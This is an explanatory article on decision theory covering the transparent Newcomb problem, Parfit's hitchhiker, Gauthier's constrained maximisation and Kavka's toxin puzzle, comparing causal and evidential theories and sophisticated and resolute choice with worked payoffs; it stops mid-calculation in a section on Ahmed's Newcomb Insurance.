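The policy in the last row is the worst under one rule and the best under the other. With the empty-box rule, an agent who would leave the $1,000 beside an empty box never has to do so, because she finds the box full and takes everything. Which policy is best therefore depends on the predictor's rule, so the problem has to specify it.

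From here on, the predictor uses the rule based on a full box and is right 99 per cent of the time about what the agent would do on seeing one. The best policy is to take one box if it is full and both if it is empty. This has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, which is $10 more than taking one box in either case. Taking both in either case has an expected value of $11,000.

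### Sophisticated and resolute agents

Suppose again that the agent hears about the arrangement on Monday, the predictor examines her on Tuesday, and she sees the boxes on Wednesday. On Monday the $990,010 policy is the best plan under both CDT and EDT. Under either theory, a sophisticated agent works backward from Wednesday and finds that she will take both boxes whatever she sees, so she expects $11,000. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and carries it out. The transparent version therefore separates sophisticated from resolute choice under both theories, whereas the version with an opaque box did so only under CDT.

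If a resolute agent first hears of the problem on Tuesday night, after the prediction but before she sees the boxes, her choice depends on whether she follows CDT or EDT. Under CDT, she can no longer influence the contents, so her best plan is to take both boxes. Under EDT, her plan is still evidence about the prediction, so she plans to take only one box if it is full, and she keeps to that plan. If she first hears of the problem with the boxes in front of her, she has no earlier plan to keep, and she takes both under either theory unless she chooses updatelessly.

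Leaving the $1,000 behind looks stranger here than it did with an opaque box, because the resolute agent can see that the million is hers whatever she does. Greene reports that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius called people who would take one box here "insane". But she gives up the $1,000 only when she has found the million, since she plans to take both boxes if the second is empty. Her resolution also passes Gauthier's test, because when she sees a full box, she is much better off than she could have expected to be without the resolution.

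### Paying not to look

A sophisticated EDT agent can do better if she can avoid seeing the boxes. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes a two-step problem, Newcomb with Looking, in which the agent first chooses whether to look into the opaque box and then how many boxes to take. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* adds a fee for not looking and calls the result Viewcomb.

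Wells assumes a predictor who is 90 per cent accurate. If the EDT agent looks, she will take both boxes, which is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000. If she pays the fee and does not look, she will take one box, which is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 minus the fee. She should therefore pay up to $799,000 to stay ignorant. A CDT agent looks, because she will take both boxes whether or not she looks.

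Paying to avoid information goes against a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good, according to which it is always rational to gather more evidence before a decision if the cost is negligible. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) count this against EDT. Wells also rejects EDT but does not think Viewcomb shows it is wrong, since EDT agents still end up richer than CDT agents after paying the fee.

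A resolute EDT agent has no reason to pay, because she can look for free and take only the million-dollar box if she finds the million there. The sophisticated agent is willing to pay because she knows she will not stick to such a plan, so her willingness results from EDT and sophisticated choice together.

### A deposit of $1,001

A sophisticated agent can also get the million by changing what she will want to do on Wednesday. Suppose she can deposit $1,001 of her own money with a third party who will return it only if she takes one box. We can solve this problem by backward induction, starting with the choice she will face after making the deposit. The figures below are her net gains, counting the deposit as a loss if she does not get it back.

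| What she sees after depositing | She takes one box | She takes both |
|---|---|---|
| A full box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 − $1,001 = $999,999 |
| An empty box | $0 | $1,000 − $1,001 = −$1 |

Taking one box is better by $1 in both rows, and any deposit of more than $1,000 would also make it the better choice. Because she can see the contents, CDT and EDT agree, and the predictor's accuracy does not matter at this stage. If she makes no deposit, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. When she decides whether to deposit, she can therefore rule out two of the four combinations, which leaves depositing and taking one box, or not depositing and taking both.

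How she compares these depends on when she can make the deposit. If the offer comes on Monday, before the prediction, the deposit causally influences what the predictor finds and puts in the box. Under both CDT and EDT, depositing is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and refusing is worth $11,000, so sophisticated agents of both kinds accept.

Now suppose the offer comes on Tuesday night, when the boxes are full or empty but she has not seen them. A good predictor must have foreseen whether she would accept, because that settles what she would do with a full box. For an EDT agent, making the deposit is excellent news about the prediction, and the values are $990,000 and $11,000 as before. For a CDT agent, the deposit can no longer influence the contents. If she thinks the second box is full with probability p, then

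U(deposit) = 1,000,000p

U(no deposit) = 1,000,000p + 1,000.

She refuses, because the only effect of the deposit would be to make her give up $1,000 on Wednesday. Once the boxes are in view, an EDT agent refuses for the same reason.

| When the offer comes | Sophisticated CDT agent | Sophisticated EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | Deposits | Deposits |
| After the prediction, before she sees the boxes | Refuses | Deposits |
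| With the boxes in view | Refuses | Refuses |

As with binding, a myopic agent sees no point in the deposit even on Monday, and a resolute agent does not need it. The resolute agent averages $10 more without it, because her plan lets her take both boxes when the predictor has wrongly left the second one empty. The depositor gets nothing in that case.

The deposit has the same result as binding, but the depositor still chooses freely on Wednesday, and she takes one box because it is the better act by her own theory. Schwarz's claim that nobody can rationally decide to take one box does not apply to her, because her payoffs are no longer those of Newcomb's problem.

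Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to act predictably as though one had precommitted. They build this idea into functional decision theory, in which an agent treats her choice as fixing the output of her decision procedure, including in any predictor's model of it. A sophisticated agent can reply that the deposit matters, because leaving the $1,000 makes her $1 better off than taking it if she has made the deposit, and $1,000 worse off if she hasn't. Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason for ignoring that difference on Wednesday, and they try to supply one by pointing to how much richer their agents end up.

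### "Why ain'cha rich?"

David Lewis, who thought one should take both boxes in the original problem, reports that one-boxers sometimes taunted two-boxers by asking why they weren't rich if they were so smart. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, he answers that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. There were no millions in front of them when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He quotes Gibbard and Harper's conclusion that a good predictor who richly rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" them, so that nobody thinks the choice causes the money.

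Lewis wanted to know whether one-boxers would have to accept this conclusion too. He tried to construct a problem in which a predictor does to EDT agents what Newcomb's predictor does to CDT agents. The predictor announces that the million will be there if and only if the agent will do what is irrational under EDT. Let P(M | one) and P(M | both) be the probabilities of finding the million given each act. Since the $1,000 is a thousandth of the million, taking one box is better under EDT when P(M | one) exceeds P(M | both) + 0.001.

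Suppose that taking one box is the irrational act. An accurate predictor then rewards one-boxers, so P(M | one) is close to 1 and P(M | both) is close to 0, which makes taking one box rational under EDT. If taking both is the irrational act, the predictor rewards two-boxers, and taking both becomes rational. If the acts are tied, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million, and taking both is better by $1,000. Every case leads to a contradiction, so there can be no such problem.

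Lewis concluded that the dispute was a standoff. Two-boxers can consistently say that the riches prove nothing, but one-boxers can consistently deny it, because on their theory they never know, when they choose, that the predictor has rewarded the act the theory counts as irrational. More recently, Bales has also argued, in *Richness and rationality*, that the riches argument does not resolve the debate over CDT.

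The transparent version weakens EDT's position in the standoff. Lewis's proof concerns the agent's probabilities when she chooses, and by then an agent with transparent boxes knows what they hold. Before she looks, however, a sophisticated EDT agent can foresee that she will take both boxes and that the second box will probably be empty. Someone who would take one box can ask her why she isn't rich, and she has to answer much as Lewis did. Greene and Arbital both conclude that EDT agents cannot vindicate their theory by citing their winnings in the original problem.

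Whether anyone can rely on such winnings depends on what explains them. Wells tests this with a case he calls Bluecomb, in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box for people who have blue eyes. Every month, Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box, and Green, who does not, takes both. Blue makes about $1,000,000 a month and Green about $1,000, but Blue would have made $1,000 more each time by taking both. Blue is rich because of the observer's policy, despite choosing badly. Wells thinks that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are rich for a similar reason. If the predictor uses a brain scan, only people with a certain neural property get the chance to win a million.

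Wells contrasts this with a case in which a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. One can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, people who take it for free gain $1,000 and people who pay lose $2,000. Everyone has the same chance of finding the cheque, so the difference in their wealth does reflect how well they choose. He concludes that comparing people's wealth is informative only when they have had equal opportunities.

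A one-boxer can object that eye colour is a poor model of what Newcomb's predictor detects. Blue eyes do not make anyone take one box, and Green could change how he chooses without changing what the observer sees. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor detects something tied to the choice itself. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their opponents may not control which decision procedure they use but do control what they do, and that predictably taking one box is enough to get the million. Wells would answer that this no longer helps at the time of the choice, because an agent facing an empty box cannot fill it by taking only that box. The two sides still disagree about whether to judge the act from the moment of choice or from before the prediction.

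### Changing the theory instead of the act

Greene tries to make that disagreement precise by treating decision theory as an experimental science. A pharmaceutical researcher varies the treatment, keeps other factors fixed and observes what happens to the disease. A decision theorist can run a similar experiment in thought and observe how much money people get. But the theorist could vary either the act or the decision theory that the agent follows.

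If we vary a person's choice and hold fixed everything it cannot causally influence, the contents of the boxes stay the same, so anyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than they would by taking one. This holds whether the boxes are opaque or transparent. If we instead give people different decision theories before the predictor examines them, most of those whose theory leads them to take one box get the million, and most of the others get $1,000. This also holds in both versions of the problem, provided that the first group's theory has them take one box even when they can see the million.

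Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene thinks that the dispute over taking one box is about what to vary, rather than about causal and evidential expected utility. He argues for varying the theory. Bad luck, false beliefs and limited abilities can prevent people from getting what they want, but he finds it odd to treat rationality as a further handicap. If we remove the other differences between people, those who do best should be the most rational.

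The approach does not reward every act that is good news. In the smoking case, giving someone a different decision theory does not change her genes or her chance of disease, and can only affect whether she enjoys smoking. Theories under which she smokes therefore do better, so Greene's test gives the same answer as CDT.

For a fair test, Greene assumes that agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to reason. He also requires "theory-extensionality", meaning that the conditions for rewards and penalties must not essentially refer to the theory the agent uses. A demon who kills everyone who follows CDT violates this requirement, and the deaths are no evidence about how well CDT guides choices. Greene compares judging CDT by such deaths to judging a flu treatment by a trial in which someone poisons all the patients who receive it. Newcomb's problem meets the requirement because the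 predictor responds to what people will do. Someone who will take one box because she dislikes carrying two gets the same million as a committed follower of EDT.

For this reason, Greene denies that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards people for taking one box, and the dispute is about whether that is irrational. He charitably reads Lewis, and Gibbard and Harper, as saying only that the predictor rewards an act that happens to be irrational. He thinks anyone who judges rationality by the effects of acts should accept that rational people end up poorer in these cases.

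By Greene's test, resolute choice does better than sophisticated choice whenever the agent hears about the problem before the prediction. He compares McClennen's resolute agent to someone who drops an anchor when she recognises the best plan, and later judges her acts from that point. But an agent who hears about the problem only after the prediction has no earlier plan to follow, so a theory that does not depend on having made a plan can do better still. Greene considers Meacham's cohesive decision theory, under which agents follow the strategy they would have chosen by their initial credences, before they had any evidence, but he finds it hard to apply. If the prediction takes place at noon on 1 July 2017, taking one box is causally the better strategy only for an agent located before then, and someone with no evidence has no clear idea of the date.

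Greene also starts the test only when the agent can adopt a theory. If the predictor made its prediction before she was born, her theory could not have influenced it, and comparing rich and poor agents would test whatever process created them. So his approach does not support taking one box in that case.

Even where the theory makes people richer, one can doubt that this makes the resulting act rational. The online essay *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* gives the example of someone who is rewarded every time she sincerely believes the conclusion of a fallacious argument. She would benefit from becoming someone who believes such conclusions, but the reward would not make the argument any better. Leaving $1,000 in a transparent box may be similar. Greene's opponents can accept all his results about which theory makes people richest and still say that these results show only which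 theory it would be profitable to have.

### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz doubts that a disposition to take one box makes people richer in general. He describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge, with the usual transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. A demon has tried to find out what the agent would do in Newcomb's original problem. The demon puts $1 million in the opaque box if she would take both boxes there, and leaves it empty if she would take only one.

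Everybody should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. If the demon makes no mistakes, people who are disposed to take one box in the original problem get $1,000 and people who are disposed to take both get $1,001,000. The one-boxing disposition therefore costs $1,000,000 here. With an equally good predictor, it gains $999,000 in the original problem. If someone has a chance p of meeting the original problem and a chance r of meeting the revenge, the disposition is worth having when

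999,000p > 1,000,000r,

which is to say when the original problem is very slightly more likely. Schwarz sees no reason to think that it is, since both cases are equally far-fetched.

Newcomb's Revenge passes Greene's test for a fair problem, because the demon responds to how the agent would act and not to her decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares have a stricter, informal standard, on which a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They mention a case much like Schwarz's, in which a mind reader pays people for being disposed to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but they set it aside because one can invent such a penalty for any theory. Schwarz answers that the predictor in the original problem also favours people with a certain disposition, so he does not see why Newcomb's Revenge should be less fair.

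The one real difference between the cases is that in the original problem, the prediction is about the act the agent is now choosing, so she can make it true or false. In the revenge, nothing she does with the boxes in front of her affects whether the demon was right. This is a principled reason for treating the cases separately, but it is less clear that it makes one of them fair, because in both cases a CDT agent cannot influence the contents of the opaque box by the time she chooses.

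The stricter standard also needs careful interpretation when the boxes are transparent. Someone who finds the second box empty has lost the million because of what she would have done had it been full, a situation she is not in and may never face. If her "behaviour in the problem at hand" means only what she actually does, the transparent problem is unfair too. Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as a fair test, so they must count her whole policy, including what she would do if she saw something else. They admit that they have no precise definition of fairness. One of their examples penalises anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular agent. The penalty depends only on what people do, but others can escape it and that agent never can.

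A commenter on Schwarz's post gives a different answer, which does not depend on a definition of fairness. People constantly decide whether to trust others by judging their character, and those who would not abuse the trust do well. Demons who penalise people for being trustworthy are rare. If this is right, p is much larger than r in ordinary life, and the disposition to take one box is beneficial.

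This seems plausible as a claim about trust. People naturally want to deal with partners who will keep an agreement, and few want to pay those who will not. But most everyday cases of trust are not good examples of Newcomb's problem. Neal stipulates that the participants care only about the money from that one occasion, and not about affecting later predictions or what anyone else receives. Another comment on Schwarz's post adds that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and doing the right thing. Someone with these concerns has reasons to keep an agreement when the time comes, even if she follows CDT and plans in the sophisticated way, so her good results do not favour resolute choice.

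Resolute choice would do better in cases where somebody judges the agent's character accurately, the two will not deal with each other again, and she would gain by breaking her word. Such cases may well be more common than Newcomb's Revenge, but nobody in this exchange offers a count. Even a count would not show that resolute choice is best everywhere. Greene himself suspects that no decision theory does best in every appropriate test, and people who take both boxes would do better in a world with enough of Schwarz's demons.

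## Parfit's hitchhiker and Kavka's toxin puzzle

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a traveller whose car breaks down in a desert. She stops the only other driver, a stranger, and offers him a great reward for taking her home. She cannot pay him until they arrive, so he has to rely on her promise. She cannot lie convincingly, and she knows that she never does what she believes will be worse for her. Once she is home, paying the reward would be worse for her than keeping it. She therefore knows that she would break her promise. The driver can tell, so he leaves her in the desert.

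The driver plays the role of Newcomb's predictor, but he needs only an ordinary ability to judge whether the hitchhiker will keep her word.

### The traveller's choice

Parfit gives no figures, so suppose that getting home tonight is worth $10,000 to the traveller, the reward is $1,000, and the trip costs the driver $200 in time and fuel. The driver moves first, and the traveller has a choice only if he takes her home.

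```
The driver judges the traveller
 |
 |-- He expects no payment and drives on
 |      traveller $0, driver $0
 |
 |-- He expects payment and takes her home
        |
        |-- She pays
        |      traveller $9,000, driver $800
        |
        |-- She keeps the money
               traveller $10,000, driver -$200
```

A sophisticated traveller starts with the choice she will face at home. Keeping the money will be $1,000 better than paying, so she deletes the branch on which she pays. CDT and EDT both favour keeping it, because once she is home neither act can cause or indicate that the driver left her behind. A driver who can predict her choice expects to lose $200 by taking her home, so he drives on. She ends up with $0, although she and the driver would both have preferred that he take her home and she pay.

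Deciding to keep her promise would get her home, but Parfit argues that she cannot decide to do something she knows she will not do. To make the decision, she would have to believe that she sometimes acts against her own interests, and he assumes that she would believe this only if it were true.

A resolute traveller adopts the plan of paying while she is still at the roadside. The driver sees that she intends to pay and will, so he takes her home. She then pays and is left with $9,000. This works under both CDT and EDT because she makes her plan before the driver decides, unlike someone who first hears about Newcomb's problem after the prediction.

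### How good a judge the driver must be

Let R be the probability that the driver judges a traveller correctly, and assume it is the same for those who will pay and those who will not. A traveller who will pay can expect 9,000R, and one who will not can expect 10,000(1 − R). The disposition to pay is worth having when

9,000R > 10,000(1 − R),

or when R is above about 0.526. With a driver who is right 90 per cent of the time, it is worth $8,100, against $1,000 for the disposition to keep the money.

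The required accuracy depends on the payoffs, as Barnes (1997) notes for cases of this kind in *Constraint Games and the Orthodox Theory of Rationality*. If the rescue is worth v and the reward is c, the accuracy R must exceed v/(2v − c). For a rescue worth $10,000, a reward of $9,000 would raise the threshold to about 0.909. If the traveller would die in the desert, values her life at $1,000,000 and owes $1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.50025. Her payoffs are then those of the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with $1,000 subtracted from each, except that a stranded traveller has no choice to make.

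A driver may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Let p be the chance that he takes someone who will pay, and q the chance that he takes someone who will not. Being disposed to pay is better when 9,000p > 10,000q, so p must be more than 10/9 times q. If a generous driver takes 95 per cent of the honest travellers and 90 per cent of the dishonest ones, being disposed to pay is worse. Parfit similarly says that it may be best to appear trustworthy without being so, and he assumes that people are transparent to rule this out.

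### Constrained maximisation

Gauthier built a theory of morality on the same reasoning. MacIntosh (2022) describes the problem behind it as one in which people can gain only by committing themselves to an act that will be to their disadvantage, because the commitment gives others evidence of what they will do. The main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people choose independently whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they meet once and one of them faces these payoffs, with the other's being the mirror image:

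| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $600 | $0 |
| She defects | $900 | $300 |

Each player gets $300 more by defecting, whatever the other does. If both reason this way, each gets $300 instead of the $600 they would have got if both had cooperated.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier contrasts two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does what has the best expected result for herself, so she defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she takes to be constrained maximisers and defects against those she takes to be straightforward ones. Two constrained maximisers who recognise each other get $600 each. In *Two Gauthiers?* (1989), MacIntosh explains that Gauthier hoped to justify moral conduct from self-interest this way, since moral rules ask people not to exploit those who cooperate with them.

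Gauthier did not need people to be transparent. He supposed that they are "translucent", so that others can judge their dispositions with some reliability but not with certainty. Set the payoff at 0 for a person who is exploited and 1 for the person who exploits her, with d for each if both defect and c for each if both cooperate. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p now be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximiser who meets a constrained one manages to exploit her. In all other encounters both people defect. The expected payoffs are

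constrained: d + rp(c − d) − (1 − r)qd

straightforward: d + rq(1 − d).

The constrained disposition is better when

p/q > (1 − d)/(c − d) + (1 − r)d / [r(c − d)].

With the dollar amounts above, d is 1/3 and c is 2/3, and the condition becomes p/q > 1 + 1/r. If half the population is constrained, p must be more than three times q. For example, if p is 80 per cent and q is 20 per cent, a constrained maximiser expects $300 + $120 − $30 = $390 and a straightforward one $300 + $60 = $360. If q rises to 30 per cent, the constrained maximiser expects $375 and the straightforward one $390, so the straightforward disposition is better. If only one person in ten is constrained, p must be more than eleven times q.

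The traveller needed a much smaller ratio because she chooses last. A driver who misjudges her may leave her behind, but he cannot take her money and then refuse to drive. A constrained maximiser, however, may cooperate with someone who defects, so she needs to be good at judging others and easy to judge herself.

### From a good disposition to a rational act

These calculations show when a disposition benefits the agent. Gauthier also claims that acting on such a disposition is rational, even when another act would have a better result. Parfit agrees that the traveller has good reason to make herself trustworthy if she can, but denies that this makes paying rational.

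One of Parfit's arguments uses a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man will probably be killed whether he obeys or refuses, so he takes a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber can only flee. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality" because taking the drug was rational even though what the man does under its influence is not.

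A defender of Gauthier might answer that the drug takes away the man's control, whereas the traveller pays knowingly. In another of Parfit's cases, the agent acts on a considered belief. Two people live on an island. One has a bomb, always carries out his threats, and forces the other to work as his slave, though he has to leave the slave a life worth living. The slave then turns himself into someone who transparently ignores all threats and believes it is rational to do so. This frees him, because threatening him is now pointless. One day the man with the bomb forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both up unless the former slave gives him a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it by refusing.

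Gauthier revised his view in later papers, though Barnes thinks his basic position stayed the same. In "In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor" (1989), he still defended acting on rational dispositions. According to Barnes, Gauthier accepted that this means taking $1,000,000 rather than $1,001,000 when both boxes are transparent. Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, reads Gauthier's 1989 paper as distinguishing an agent's aim from the policy that serves it. On this reading, an agent may aim to do as well as possible, but it is a separate question whether choosing the most profitable act on every occasion is the best policy for doing so.

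In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier was thinking about plans carried out over time, and he cited McClennen's book as a groundbreaking study of them. This later view includes his test for resolutions, which requires that keeping a resolution leave the agent better off than if she had never made it. The traveller passes when she pays, since she has $9,000 and would otherwise have had nothing. Someone whose threat has failed usually does not pass, because carrying it out leaves her worse off than if she had never made it. Under the same test, the former slave may hand over the coconut, because he would have been better off as a living slave than dead.

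Parfit (2001) replies by changing the story so that the man would have died some time ago if he had not learned to ignore threats. His disposition has then made his life better on the whole, even if it kills him now, so by Gauthier's test he should still refuse the coconut. Parfit finds this unacceptable, although he grants that the view has some appeal for promises. This is a difficulty for Gauthier because the traveller's payment passes his test for the same reason, a benefit that she already has and can no longer lose.

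A partial answer is that the traveller's payment was always the price of the ride, while the islander never planned the explosion, which happened only because the other man forgot whom he was threatening. Dean observes that the awkward cases for constrained maximisation all depend on someone's mistaken prediction. Straightforward maximisers, like the stranded traveller, do badly even when everyone judges everyone else correctly. Dean leaves open how much this difference matters, but it suggests that the coconut case is a poor guide to what the traveller should do when the driver has judged her correctly.

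MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, raises a different problem. Before the driver decides, the traveller's best disposition is to pay. Once she is home, her best disposition is to keep the money. If rational acts are those that express the best disposition, she should now switch and refuse to pay. If she cannot switch, the disposition forces her to pay but does not make paying rational. Dean thinks it perverse to say that a policy becomes wrong when the only change is that the situation it was meant for has arisen. MacIntosh would say that something important has changed, since the disposition can no longer influence the driver.

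MacIntosh himself proposes that the agent change her preferences. If the traveller came to value keeping her word to people like the driver more than she values $1,000, paying would be the best act by her own values at the time. A sophisticated traveller would then foresee that she would pay, and the driver would take her home. The change has the same effect as a deposit that she forfeits if she refuses to pay, and it makes resolute choice unnecessary. But people may not be able to acquire a preference at will just because having it would be useful.

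### A million dollars for an intention

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, asks a similar question about intentions. The billionaire in his puzzle pays $1,000,000 if a brain scanner finds at midnight that the agent intends to drink the toxin the following afternoon. The money will then be in her account by 10 a.m., and she knows that she may change her mind and keep it. If we put the cost of a day's illness, which does no lasting harm, at $5,000, the results are:

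| | She drinks | She does not drink |
|---|---|---|
| She intended to at midnight | $995,000 | $1,000,000 |
| She did not intend to | −$5,000 | $0 |

She would gladly be ill for a day to become a millionaire. But in the afternoon she will be $5,000 better off if she doesn't drink the toxin, whether or not she has been paid. By then she can check her account, so CDT and EDT again agree. A sophisticated agent foresees that she will not drink.

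Kavka argues that she therefore cannot intend to drink the toxin. He thinks intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act, rather than commands she could give herself at midnight. The million gives her a reason to have the intention but no reason to drink. He compares this with belief, which depends on evidence, so people cannot believe whatever they like. She also cannot plan to form the intention and drop it after midnight, because with that plan she would not intend to drink, but at most intend to form that intention.

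The contract also forbids the usual ways of binding oneself. She may not arrange that, if she fails to drink, a hitman will kill her or her assets will go to her least favourite political party. Nor may she use hypnosis or deliberate forgetting. According to *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely, though not universally, agree that an ordinary rational agent could not form the intention to drink just by making a decision.

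The puzzle also arises with an imperfect scanner. Wapner (2024) considers an imperfect lie detector and cites estimates that current methods are 70 to 80 per cent accurate. Suppose the detector is right 75 per cent of the time. If someone sincerely says that she intends to drink, and later drinks whether or not she was paid, her expected gain is 0.75 × $1,000,000 − $5,000 = $745,000. If she says it falsely, her expected gain is $250,000. The intention is therefore still worth having, but the sophisticated agent still cannot form it.

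A resolute agent may be able to form the intention to drink the toxin, because she knows that she carries out plans that were best when she adopted them and can therefore predict that she will drink it in the afternoon. She receives the million and is ill for a day, for a net payoff of $995,000. McClennen endorses this. In his version of the puzzle, the machine tests for the capacity to act on the plan as well as the intention.

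### Is it rational to drink?

Gauthier agrees that she should drink. Once she has made a sincere commitment at midnight, she should consider only acts compatible with it in the afternoon. Her commitment also passes his later test, since she ends up $995,000 richer than if she had never made it.

Michael Bratman disagrees in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, although he too thinks that intentions should resist change, because people have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate with each other and with their own later plans. Someone who has decided to go to the theatre and finds that the tickets cost more than she expected may reasonably go in without thinking again, even if she would have chosen a concert on reflection. Bratman judges habits of reconsidering by their long-run results, and such habits can make it reasonable to stick to a plan that fresh deliberation would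 have overturned.

McClennen argued that this standard should lead Bratman to resolute choice. If habits are reasonable because they help people coordinate with one another, they should also help a person coordinate with her future self. In the evening, it is in her interest to plan to drink the toxin and to be able to carry out the plan, but in the afternoon it is in her interest not to drink. A habit of not reconsidering would solve this problem and earn her a million dollars.

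Bratman answers with an objection that J. J. C. Smart had made to rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules with the best consequences. Smart argued that if someone accepts a rule only for its consequences, and can see that following it this time will make things worse, following it anyway is "superstitious rule-worship". Bratman therefore limits his defence of stable intentions. If dropping a plan would obviously be better, even allowing for the effort of reconsidering, the agent should reconsider unless she has a special reason to distrust her judgement. This is usually not obvious to the theatre-goer, but it is to the person holding the toxin, so she should not drink, and if she foresees this she cannot get the money.

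Bratman makes an exception for people who design artificial planners. A designer can build in whatever habits work best in the long run, which may include resolute ones. The designer does not have to justify each of the machine's acts from the position of an agent who sees that the act is harmful.

*Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1999) proposes a way to keep some resolutions without keeping all of them. According to Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman found resolute choice too rigid but thought sophisticated choice could not explain why people should sometimes stick to a plan even when they now rank another option higher. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives his extra condition in two parts. If the agent keeps the resolution, she must be glad of it when the plan ends, and if she breaks it, she must regret doing so.

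The television viewer who planned to watch one episode meets both parts of Bratman's condition. After a second episode she wishes she had stopped, and she would have been pleased if she had. A person who drinks the toxin might be glad of her plan as a whole, because it made her rich. But if she were paid and then didn't drink it, she would have both the money and her health, and nothing to regret. The traveller who doesn't pay the driver the $1,000 has nothing to regret either, if she cares only about herself. Bratman's condition therefore supports resolve against a passing temptation, but not in either of the cases with a predictor.

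### Detecting an intention and predicting an act

Barnes classes Newcomb's problem as a "behaviour game" and both the hitchhiker and the toxin puzzle as "disposition games". A predictor who expects someone to take one box is wrong if she takes both, whereas Kavka's scanner is still correct if it detects her intention to drink at midnight and she changes her mind at noon. The toxin puzzle is therefore Newcomb-like only to the extent that her intention is a reliable sign of what she will do. Barnes notes that it would become a behaviour game if the billionaire based the payment on a direct prediction of whether she will drink.

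Parfit's driver is somewhere in between. He looks for signs that the hitchhiker's promise is sincere, but he wants the money, so if she does not pay, he has made a mistake by his own standards.

The difference matters most for a myopic agent. At the roadside she sincerely plans to pay, because that plan looks best. A driver who can detect only lies takes her home, and she then keeps the money. A driver who knows how such people behave leaves her where she is. The same is true of the toxin:

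| Agent | Judge detects present sincerity | Judge predicts the later act |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic traveller | $10,000 | $0 |
| Sophisticated traveller | $0 | $0 |
| Resolute traveller | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Myopic toxin agent | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Sophisticated toxin agent | $0 | $0 |
| Resolute toxin agent | $995,000 | $995,000 |

Nobody can decide to be myopic for the occasion, because she would have to overlook what she already knows. Barnes thinks, however, that people can cultivate a weakness of will with a similar effect. Someone who accepts the orthodox view, on which neither paying nor drinking is rational, may still train herself to be disposed to pay or drink. A judge who looks only for the disposition will reward her, and she may then fail to act on it, and so avoid paying or drinking. Barnes concludes that followers of the orthodox view do better in disposition games than followers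 of Gauthier, who always pay or drink.

Gauthier suggested to Barnes a principle that would block this. Under it, someone can rationally intend an act only if she would intend it were she perfectly rational. Barnes objects that assuming perfect rationality takes away the useful ability to constrain oneself through a controlled weakness. His result also depends on a judge who can detect the disposition but cannot predict the act. If the driver can tell that the hitchhiker's resolve will fail when they reach her house, training it gains her nothing.

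The two cases also differ in whether the later act benefits anyone. Drinking the toxin does not, but paying the driver rewards him for his trouble and keeps a promise he relied on. Many people would pay for those reasons, and a sophisticated traveller who knew that she cared enough about those reasons could expect to pay too. The conviction that she ought to pay is therefore weak evidence for resolute choice, unless the traveller is assumed to care only about her own gain.

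Drinking the toxin helps nobody. The billionaire asked only for an intention and said that she is free to change her mind, so she wrongs no one by pouring the toxin away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such situations "autonomous benefit cases", where forming an intention is beneficial but carrying it out is not. If she has a reason to drink, it must come from the plan itself. This makes the toxin puzzle a purer test of resolute choice than the hitchhiker. It is also harder for defenders of resolute choice, who have to say that she should make herself ill even though she already has the money.

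## Two sequences of bets that cost causal decision theorists money

In the cases so far, a sophisticated agent does badly because a predictor withholds a reward from her. A causal decision theorist can reply, as Lewis did, that the reward was never within her reach. Critics of CDT have therefore looked for problems in which a CDT agent knowingly ends up worse off than if she had made other choices open to her. Arif Ahmed presented one in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), Oesterheld and Conitzer devised another, in which the agent pays to avoid an offer she could have declined for free.

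### Newcomb Insurance

Ahmed's case, Newcomb Insurance, begins with a lower-stakes version of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. After she has chosen, but before anyone opens the opaque box, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. She can bet that it was right, and win $25 or lose $75, or bet that it was wrong, and win $75 or lose $25.

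A plan combines a choice of boxes with a bet, so there are four plans. The last column of the table gives the average result if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time whatever the agent does.

| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that the prediction was right | $125 | −$75 | $123 |
| One box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 | $75 |
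| Both boxes, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 | −$23 |

A sophisticated agent starts with the bet. If the predictor's accuracy is R, the two bets are worth

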